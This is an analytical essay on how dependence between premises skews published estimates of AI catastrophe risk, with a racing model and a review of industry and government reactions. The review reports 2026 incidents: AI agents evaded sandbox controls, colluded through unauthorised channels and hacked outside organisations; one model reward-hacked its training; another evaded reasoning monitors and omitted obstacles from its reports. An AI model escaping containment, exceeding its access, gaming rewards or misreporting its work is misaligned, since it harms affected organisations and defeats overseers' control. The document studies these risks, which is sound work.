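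Forecasters may give low numbers because they distrust long arguments, whatever they think of each step. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The researchers found that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt such arguments as a way of forecasting.

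A scorer's general distrust of long arguments, like Carlsmith's doubt about his whole picture, should weaken as they suppose more of the steps to be true. The researchers also reported that sceptics partly relied on an assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That is a good reason to doubt the early premises, but once misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, the world has already changed greatly. A superforecaster who still used that assumption to justify 5 percent for disempowerment would not be fully conditioning on the earlier premises. Other reasons are less affected by supposing those premises. For example, some sceptics thought it would remain difficult even for advanced AI to kill every human, and a trillion dollars of damage would not necessarily change that.

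A reader of the study pointed out that the worried group also had a long chain in its argument. The group's summary of its own position began by saying that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely", a point the sceptics left out when they summarised the group's view. Each side therefore doubted a different chain, and a habit of rating long chains as improbable would push their estimates in opposite directions.

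The researchers had asked both groups to find the questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds most. One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. For each question, the participants said how their probability of catastrophe would change with the answer. They were conditioning on answers they would soon have, which Carlsmith's reviewers could not do.

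Once the answers are known, researchers will be able to compare how much people expected to change their estimates with how much they actually do. If people change them much more than they expected after a dangerous result, that would support the claim that they condition too little when they only imagine such a result. It would not be decisive, since people can also overreact to a dramatic event or change their minds because of other news.

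The study's researchers did not know how participants would update if several of the questions were answered in the same direction. They assumed the answers were connected, because a world where METR finds signs of power-seeking is probably also one where AI can write and deploy other AI without help. But they had not asked participants how strong the connection was. The two groups also disagreed about how well society would respond to danger from advanced AI, and a scorer needs a view on that before deciding whether bad early results should raise or lower the later scores.

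## Whether visible danger has made developers and governments more careful

In 2020, Ben Garfinkel argued that people would notice misaligned AI well before it could cause a catastrophe, but he had no examples. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test. How developers and governments reacted is evidence on whether trouble at one step makes people more careful at the next.

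If visible danger makes developers and governments more careful, an incident should make a later dangerous release less likely. A short pause is a sign of caution, but it lowers the probability of Carlsmith's later premises only if developers repair the fault during the pause, or if their caution lasts until much more dangerous systems arrive. Nobody can observe the same year without the incidents, so we can only look at how much the companies stopped, for how long, and what they released afterwards.

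### Two disclosures in July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could attack computer systems, for which the company had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and began working together through unauthorised channels. Many were stuck on test problems and went looking for answers elsewhere. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data there. Some agents refused to take part, reasoning that the hacking was unethical.

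Hugging Face reported the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Carlsmith had expected incidents of this kind.

In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent communicate in this way and gain internet access it was not supposed to have. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI later said some early signals should have triggered a faster response. It also had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not running it on the tests. It estimated that the improved version it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Gradual progress can therefore produce warnings that nobody acts on, because someone has to look for them and tell the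 people who can stop the work.

OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the instructions had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything.

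One company's accident can therefore make another more careful, which matters because Carlsmith worried about many developers each deciding independently. But Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for up to three months, and Anthropic might have taken longer to find them if OpenAI's incidents had stayed secret. In September, Anthropic said that its audits before release had not shown that "misalignment of this severity" was present.

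### What the companies stopped

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it began the review. It later paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. On August 31, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had resumed the tests and most of the training, with new software to block a model that tries to escape.

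Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each kind of work resume once it judged that work safe. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

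OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level, but judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported, but limited the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

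Later that month, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, according to a company statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also scrapped an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, explaining that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17.

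| What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | From July 23, a few weeks at most | Running again by August 31 with tighter controls |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL training | Several weeks | Mostly running again by August 31 |
| OpenAI's RL training of its latest models for release | Two weeks | Resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | Restarted |
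| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days in September | Resumed on October 1 without internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Scrapped | GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later |

OpenAI said its pauses brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. But every pause in the table that has ended did so within weeks, and neither company gave up a type of system the way some countries gave up nuclear reactors after accidents.

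### Whether the incident caused the caution

OpenAI described the cause of its August pause in different ways. In *Path to Astra*, it said it had paused some training after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems more secure. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune adds that OpenAI's policy had already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level.

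A rule triggered by a model's abilities applies whether its aims are good or bad, so it does not by itself make the premises dependent. Suppose a company pauses whenever its models become dangerously good at hacking, and this cuts the chance of a quick release from 90 to 60 percent. If models become that good equally often whether alignment is hard or easy, the chance of a quick release is 60 percent in both cases. The pause lowers the risk, but the two premises are independent, and multiplying their probabilities is still correct. Negative dependence requires developers to hold back more when they find that a system is hard to align.

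GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example, because OpenAI scrapped it for failing to stay within its instructions. Anthropic also reacted to signs of misalignment before any incident became public. In February, it discarded three days of training on a model after noticing that the model had learned to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. In April, it froze changes to its RL training environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise) for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

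These repairs are the kind Rohin Shah had in mind when he argued in 2019 that researchers would find and fix faults as they appeared. They seem to have helped. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments of the kind it normally tries to remove. In cybersecurity simulations, this model tried to escape its restrictions, attacked other organisations' systems and interfered with how it was being scored. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as badly.

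But Anthropic admitted that by the spring, its teams were producing environments faster than it could check them. Reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automated checks. Repairs reduced the problem but did not keep up with it, and Anthropic suspected that the faults it missed had contributed to the incidents. Its security work had also overlooked the tests run by outside companies, where the three incidents happened.

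### Whether the repairs lasted

OpenAI used the hardest problems from the July test to check whether its models would still attack systems that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far, which suggests that a few weeks of work had fixed a serious fault.

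The fix did not extend reliably to other models. The research model that reached the internet in September did so within three weeks of Astra's release, and GPT-6.1 Astra then had trouble staying within its instructions. A scorer who took Astra's perfect result as proof that the problem was solved would have had to reverse that judgement within a month.

OpenAI also used the September pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then repaired. The company said it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (*The Straits Times*, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a trial review earlier in the year. Agents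 could have used one of these to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its released products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The next model was harder to assess. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading the software that monitors its written reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI released that met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's policy. thezvi expected tests to become more misleading over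 time, and so took similar scores to mean that OpenAI was losing ground.

If that is right, developers' reactions to visible trouble will protect people less as models improve. In the earlier example, the chance that alignment is hard and release is quick rose from 17 to 27.5 percent when the share of hard-alignment futures with visible trouble fell from 80 to 50 percent, even though developers reacted to visible trouble just as strongly.

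### Competition between developers

In February 2026, five months before the incidents became public, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop developing models when it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change was not a reaction to the incidents, but it shows that a company may plan to be less careful when competitors are close behind.

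On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. By the end of August, Anthropic had said that it had also paused some training, and it distinguished between one company slowing down and the whole industry slowing together. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for greater coordination on pacing, and Anthropic said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this as soon as possible.

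A simple model shows why a company might want coordination even if it is already worried. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each able to go faster by spending less on safety. The danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, and when they know more about each other's abilities. Rivals can learn from an incident like the one in July both how dangerous the technology is and how capable the company's models are.

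The effect of learning about the danger can be worked out in a version with two companies. Let s be the leader's safety effort, from 0 to 1, and let k be the chance of disaster if it makes no effort, so that the chance of disaster is k(1 − s). The other company is behind by d, which means it can win only by putting in at least d less safety effort than the leader. It values its own success at 1, the leader's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, so e measures how much it dislikes losing. It will let the leader win as long as

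$$(1-e)\,[1-k(1-s)] \ge 1-k(1-s+d)$$

The left side is what the trailing company expects if the leader wins, and the right side is what it expects if it overtakes by cutting safety. Rearranging gives the highest safety effort that the leader can make without being overtaken:

$$s = 1 + \frac{d}{e} - \frac{1}{k}$$

Suppose the lead is 0.2, e is 0.25, and both companies think k is 70 percent when it is really 90. The leader can make a safety effort of 0.37, which leaves a 57 percent chance of disaster. If both companies then learn the true value of k from a visible incident, both behave more safely. The trailing company has less to gain from cutting corners, so the leader can raise its effort to 0.69, and the chance of disaster falls to 28 percent.

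But if the leader loses half its lead while it pauses, the highest safety effort it can sustain falls to 0.29 and the chance of disaster rises to 64 percent, higher than before the incident. The result is the same if the leader keeps its whole lead but the trailing company becomes twice as averse to losing, as governments might if they began to see the technology as a weapon. If the two companies are level, neither can sustain any safety effort, however well they understand the danger.

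The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out customers, lawsuits and the chance that a company's staff refuse to go on. But it shows why the 2026 pauses are hard to extrapolate. A leading company may lose little by pausing for two weeks. If a much more dangerous system needed a year of safety work, the company would have to give up far more of its lead, and its behaviour in August is weak evidence of whether it would. In the model, a law requiring both companies to make a safety effort of at least 0.8 would cut the chance of disaster to 18 percent, because neither could gain by doing less.

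### What governments did

The US government did not impose such a law in the months after the incidents. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The article also reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

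Members of Congress proposed going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause the development of systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the government had a working review process. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes). After the November elections, the bill was still in committee in both chambers.

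Anthropic also wrote a draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would let the government ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if there was a foreseeable risk that the model would soon kill or badly hurt over 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. According to Baker Botts, none of the recently disclosed incidents had done that much harm. A judge would therefore have to act on a prediction of something much worse than anything that had happened. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires a thousand times the bill's $1 billion threshold in damage, so a government that used this power promptly could act long before that premise came true.

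The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports 56 percent in one such poll.

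The question combined AI with data centres, which many voters disliked for other reasons, so the answers don't show a reaction to the July incidents. Landes reports that about 33 of roughly 45 local measures to restrict data centres passed, though Crowell & Moring put the number above 40. Landes also reports that voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. To measure the effect of the incidents, a poll would have to ask about AI safety separately, using the same question before and after July. An experiment could do better by telling a random half of the participants about the Hugging Face incident and comparing their support for regulation with that of the other half.

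Some of the reaction in Congress concerned safety incidents. House Democrats asked five AI companies to report such incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Members of both parties formed a group whose work would include assessing the causes of AI malfunctions. Lau and colleagues also report that Representative Lori Trahan was revising a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. These steps would make trouble more visible, as the case for negative dependence requires, but a reporting rule does not stop anyone from releasing a model.

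Even with a new majority, a binding law may be years away. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that Trump can veto bills until January 2029, that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and that Democrats disagree about what they want. It warns that many proposals might not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

### How far the events of 2026 should move a scorer

Suppose visible danger leads to lasting restraint in a responsive world, while companies in an unresponsive world repair the particular fault and carry on. If a scorer considers the two equally likely, they might give companies a 90 percent chance of pausing for a few weeks after incidents like these in a responsive world. They might put the chance at 60 percent in an unresponsive one, since even a careless company wants to keep its own systems secure. Observing the pauses would then raise the scorer's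 probability of a responsive world from 50 to 60 percent.

The absence of a binding federal law by the start of December is only weak evidence the other way, because laws take time. If the chance of having no law that soon is 70 percent in a responsive world and 95 percent in an unresponsive one, the scorer should end up at about 53 percent. This estimate assumes that the pauses and the lack of a law are independent within each kind of world, which could be wrong, since companies may pause partly to persuade politicians that a law is unnecessary.

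The longer Congress goes without passing a law, the stronger the evidence that the world is unresponsive. Suppose the chance of having no law by the end of 2027 is 30 percent in a responsive world and 80 percent in an unresponsive one. If Congress has passed no law by then, and the pauses are still no longer than those of 2026, the scorer's probability of a responsive world should fall to 36 percent. The scorer should then give less weight to the idea that one frightening incident would prevent the next.

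## Which kind of dependence dominates in published estimates

The events of 2026 bear on one link between premises, the effect of visible danger on later restraint. A published estimate contains many links, some positive and some negative. How ignoring them changes the total also depends on whether the author lists steps to catastrophe or conditions for safety.

### Steps to catastrophe and conditions for safety

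Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that alignment research fails, a 40 percent chance that the rules on deployment fail, and a 30 percent chance that both do, the same probabilities as for the positively dependent pair from earlier. If a catastrophe requires both failures, multiplying the first two probabilities underestimates the risk, as before.

Now suppose that either failure is enough to cause catastrophe. The chance of at least one failure is 50 + 40 − 30, or 60 percent. Someone who treats the failures as independent will multiply the chances of success, 50 and 60 percent, and get a 30 percent chance of safety. That implies a 70 percent chance of catastrophe, which is ten points too high. Negative dependence would reverse both errors.

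Let A₁ to Aₙ be the steps that a catastrophe requires, or S₁ to Sₙ the conditions that safety requires. Then an author can write the risk in either of two forms:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(A_1 \text{ and} \ldots \text{and } A_n) \qquad P(\text{catastrophe}) = 1 - P(S_1 \text{ and} \ldots \text{and } S_n)$$

If the conditions on a list tend to come true together, the chance that they all do is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. Multiplying those probabilities therefore makes the risk estimate too low if the list gives conditions for catastrophe, and too high if it gives conditions for safety.

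The error can be large when the list is long. Suppose a pessimist argues that two dozen things will change between the time when people can still correct AI systems and the time when they can't, and that safety methods have to survive every change. If the methods have a 95 percent chance of surviving each change, multiplying gives a 29 percent chance that they survive them all, as in the earlier twenty-four-step example, and a 71 percent risk of catastrophe. But whether they survive each change might depend on a common factor, such as how well AI systems generalise from their training. The chance of surviving every change could then be 90 percent, with the chance for each still 95 percent, and the risk would be only 10 percent.

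Image generators can make pictures people enjoy because one general ability to learn from examples covers most of what they need to know, such as what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours go together. Someone who had put these requirements in a list like this one and treated them as independent would have thought success very unlikely. A pessimist can answer that developers improved image generators over many attempts, which was possible because a bad picture harms hardly anyone, and that they might get only one attempt with an AI too powerful to correct. That may be right, but it is a reason to give each condition a lower score, and it doesn't make the conditions independent.

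### Soares's sixteen conditions

Nate Soares made an argument of this form in 2022, in reply to people who thought he was predicting an unlikely chain of events that would end in ruin. He said that he expected ruin by default, with a probability above 90 percent within our lifetimes, and that survival needed many things to go right. He listed sixteen of them in three groups: the world has to be in a state where somebody can use AI to make things safe, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisation that builds the AI has to be able to recognise a real solution and act on it.

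Soares expected the objection that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the sixteen conditions were positively dependent, mainly because a generally competent civilisation would be more likely to meet all of them, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He added that no matter how many more problems he listed, the chance of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence.

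Suppose, for illustration, that the world has a 10 percent chance of being competent. A competent world meets each of sixteen conditions with 98 percent probability, and an incompetent world meets each with 60 percent probability. The chance of meeting all sixteen is then about 7 percent, nearly all of it from the competent world. Each condition on its own has a 64 percent chance of being met, so treating the sixteen as independent gives a chance of less than 0.1 percent. This makes survival look nearly a hundred times less likely than it is, but raises the estimated risk of ruin only from 93 percent to 99.9 percent.

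Soares's estimate therefore depends much more on how competent he thinks the world is than on the length of his list. If the chance of a competent world were 50 percent, the risk of ruin in this example would be 64 percent. His evidence for incompetence included the US government's response to COVID-19 and the small share of AI researchers who work on alignment. He thought people who hoped a warning shot would change this were imagining a world that had handled the pandemic better.

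His conditions also do not strictly all have to hold. He acknowledged that a very good technical solution might make up for poor organisation, so there are more ways to survive than the list suggests. One commenter pointed out that the argument assumes an early misaligned AI could defeat humanity. Ruin requires this, so anyone who doubts it should multiply the risk from the sixteen conditions by the probability that such an AI could defeat humanity, given that the conditions have failed.

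### Carlsmith, link by link

Carlsmith's six premises must all be true for the catastrophe he describes to happen, so any positive dependence he left out makes his 5 percent estimate too low. His reasons for each probability show which dependences he considered.

The link from strong incentives to alignment difficulty is positive, as his three-premise version showed. His 40 percent estimate for alignment difficulty also allows for caution, because he expected public backlash, regulation and legal liability to make doubtful systems less attractive to deploy.

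The earlier premises make high-impact failures more likely, but warning shots might also make people more cautious, which would make such failures less likely. Carlsmith's 65 percent already reflects both effects. He also went no higher because misaligned systems might have limited abilities or pursue only short-term goals, a doubt about the premise that is unrelated to how people react to danger.

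Caution probably weakens the positive link without reversing it, and Carlsmith's numbers support this. Of every hundred futures where APS systems are feasible, 32 have both strong incentives to build them and difficult alignment, and 65 percent of those, about 21, suffer the damage. If one in ten of the other 68 does too, the overall chance of such damage is about 28 percent, less than half the 65 percent Carlsmith gave it assuming the earlier premises. The dependence would be negative only if more than 65 percent of the other futures also suffered this damage, even though alignment is easier in those futures or there is less reason to build the systems.

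The link from a trillion dollars of damage to disempowerment is the most uncertain. Damage on this scale might lead governments to act, which would be a negative link. But if safe systems cost more or perform worse than unsafe ones, people who defend themselves with safe AI will be at a disadvantage. The alignment difficulty that helped cause the damage then also makes it harder to contain.

Carlsmith also considered a future in which people can't remove a misaligned system, perhaps because it has made so many copies of itself that removing it would require shutting down the internet. People might then agree to share power with it. This outcome would count as large damage without disempowerment, so its possibility lowers the probability of the disempowerment premise. He thought such an arrangement might not last, because a system with long-term goals would keep seeking more power and would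 have opportunities to gain it.

His last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is positively linked to the earlier ones. One reason to doubt the premise is the hope that highly intelligent minds tend to arrive at good goals. Carlsmith was sceptical of this, but even someone who takes it seriously should give it less weight after supposing that AI systems have already done enormous damage to gain power.

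Most of these links are positive overall, so if Carlsmith updated too little on the earlier premises, his total is probably too low. The exception is the step to disempowerment, because the public reaction might be stronger than he imagined. If the right probability for that step were 25 percent instead of 40, his total would fall from 5.1 to 3.2 percent.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten conditional probabilities and got a 0.4 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2043. They did not estimate the chance that it causes a catastrophe. They wrote for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, which defined AGI as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' own probabilities that such AI would exist by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 percent.

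| Step, by 2043 | Score | Effect of supposing progress towards AGI |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | First step |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | None stated |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Raises it, through cheaper and better chips |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% | Raises it |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Raises it |
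| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Lowers it |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | Lowers it |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | Lowers it |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Mixed |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | None stated |

The negative links come from people's reactions to the technology. Governments would probably regulate machines that threatened people's jobs, and a country whose rival was about to build AGI might start a war to avoid losing its power. Pandemics could create either kind of link, because better biotechnology makes natural ones less dangerous but engineered ones more likely. An AI that was already superintelligent but still expensive might advise people to slow down.

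Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a low answer. They checked whether they had overlooked other routes to AGI or used unconditional probabilities, and declared themselves "innocent of both sins". They seem to have thought about the conditions. For example, they said their probability of building enough factories and power plants would be substantially lower if they were not assuming the earlier steps.

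The order of the steps can still cause double counting. A war over Taiwan would stop most of the world's production of AI chips. If the world has massively increased chip production by 2043, as the fifth step supposes, then a war probably hasn't prevented it, and the 70 percent for avoiding war is too low. The 70 percent is reasonable if the production estimate assumes no war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said in a footnote that a different order might make more sense for some steps, including these two, but they didn't pursue it.

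The five scores for avoiding derailment can't explain much of the gap between Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate and the judges' estimates. They multiply to 38 percent, so removing all five raises the total only to 1.1 percent. The positive links among the first five steps could matter more, because those scores are lower. A system with low running costs probably needs few chips, for example, so producing enough of them is easier. Raising the production score from 46 to 80 percent to account for this would bring the total to 0.7 percent. Reaching the judges' range would take much larger changes, since ten equal scores would each have to be between 79 and 92 percent. Such changes could be justified if one cause, such as AI speeding up research, made all the early steps easier, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would rapidly accelerate progress in hardware.

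Their 0.4 percent also can't be used as the probability of Carlsmith's first premise. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguished an AI that attacks humanity once, perhaps with an engineered virus, from AI systems that become dangerous by doing ordinary work on a huge scale. Running costs hardly matter for a single attack, so their estimate is an upper bound only on the risk from cheap, widespread AI.

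### Safeguards with the same weaknesses

Some estimates give the probability that every safeguard fails. Safety engineers use the term "defence in depth" for having several safeguards, any of which could prevent an accident. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 percent if the safeguards always fail together.

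Even a rare shared cause can greatly raise the chance of total failure. If there is a 1 percent chance of a condition that defeats all ten safeguards, the chance of total failure is at least 1 percent, which is a hundred million times the naive product. Nobody would notice this from the safeguards' individual records, because each could still fail exactly 10 percent of the time.

To find out how much AI safety methods have in common, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies train models now: RLHF, which uses human feedback; a version that uses feedback from another AI; and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judged that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

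- AI abilities become extreme or increase in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models apply their alignment training in dangerous ways when they meet new situations.

In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, who rewards the winner. Dung and Mai thought this could expose a model that was pretending to be aligned, but the debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge. Representation engineering, which finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, avoids that problem, but a model that learned to deceive early might fool it. Combining the two methods would cover most of the failure conditions. Both would still be vulnerable to models generalising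 badly from their training, a danger that threatens six of the seven methods.

The exception is Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict but do not pursue their own goals. These systems would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have little reason to adopt them. The safeguards companies are most likely to use are therefore also the most likely to fail together.

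Dung and Mai called their analysis exploratory, and they did not estimate how likely any of the conditions are. Five shared weaknesses matter little if all five are very improbable. But the analysis supports their advice to prefer methods with different weaknesses, even if those methods are less reliable. If one method fails 10 percent of the time, adding a second that fails in exactly the same cases leaves the risk of both failing at 10 percent. Adding an independent method that fails 40 percent of the time reduces that risk to 4 percent.

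### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the Swiss cheese model to estimate the risk that AI destroys humanity over the next few thousand years. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction. Humanity might survive because scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (technical plateau), because people ban the research (cultural plateau), because powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy us (alignment), or because people can reliably detect and disable systems that have such a goal (oversight).

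Each score is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed, so the method follows the chain rule. If each of the four safeguards has a 10 percent chance of working, the risk is 66 percent. At 50 percent each, the risk is 6.25 percent, and at 90 percent it is 0.01 percent. Cappelen and colleagues argued that a risk of at least 5 percent is hard to avoid, though they did not choose a single figure. Someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful still needs to be at least 75 percent confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk at or below 5 percent.

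Cappelen and colleagues called the difficulties facing the four safeguards "structurally independent", but later acknowledged that the difficulties of alignment and oversight overlap. Both rely on fallible people and equipment, and AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to control. Someone who gives each safeguard a 50 percent chance of success should therefore give oversight a lower chance if alignment has failed. Lowering it to 30 percent would raise the estimated chance that all four fail from 6.25 to 8.75 percent.

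A ban is more likely to be negatively linked to successful oversight, because an accident could persuade people that AI is dangerous and give governments an obvious moment to act together. Cappelen and colleagues described a future in which safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because this early success prevents a disaster, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

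They did not expect every accident to have this effect. Small accidents are likely but unpersuasive, while accidents large enough to persuade everyone are much less likely. The AI also has to be clearly responsible, and the fault must not look easy to fix. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet countries have not banned cars or polluting devices in general. The companies involved in the 2026 incidents treated the causes as faults they could fix, so those incidents are unlikely to lead to a ban.

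A scorer who assumes that no ban happened can infer little about later safeguards. There may have been no ban because AI systems behaved well and caused no accidents, in which case alignment is more likely to succeed, or because people ignored the accidents that did happen, in which case the same people will probably oversee AI badly.

In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne found a similar conflict in a proposal that mass unemployment from automation might cause a ban on AI. Faster automation would produce more anger, but it would also make the economy depend on AI sooner, making a ban harder to carry out. They were unsure which effect was stronger.

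The problem with lists of conditions for safety returns over a long time frame, because oversight has to work in every year. Cappelen and colleagues argued that small risks build up over thousands of years unless they are perfectly correlated. If the years are independent, a risk of 0.1 percent a year leaves only a 5 percent chance of surviving 3,000 years. But suppose oversight is equally likely to carry no risk at all or a risk of 0.2 percent every year. The average risk in the first year is still 0.1 percent, yet the chance of surviving 3,000 years is 50 percent. The same risk estimate can therefore be too low because the safeguards tend to fail together, and too high because the years tend to go well or badly together.

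Cappelen and colleagues had an answer to this example. They expected AI to keep alternating between dangerous and safe as it gained new abilities, so no form of oversight would stay reliable for long. If that is right, the risks in different centuries are closer to independent, and most of the accumulated risk is real.

### Combining the two methods

Dung (2025) argued in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that the survival method gives an upper bound on the risk because it may overlook ways to survive, while Carlsmith's method gives a lower bound because it may overlook ways to fail. Dung recommended using both. But these bounds hold only if the scores are right. If readers of Cappelen and colleagues don't lower their confidence in oversight after assuming that alignment has failed, their total risk estimate could be below the true risk even though the list of survival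 routes is incomplete.

Cappelen and colleagues accepted in principle that their figure is an upper bound but doubted that it was far too high. They compared their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons the friend might stay away. The list may be incomplete, but if the friend stays away, the reason will probably be on it.

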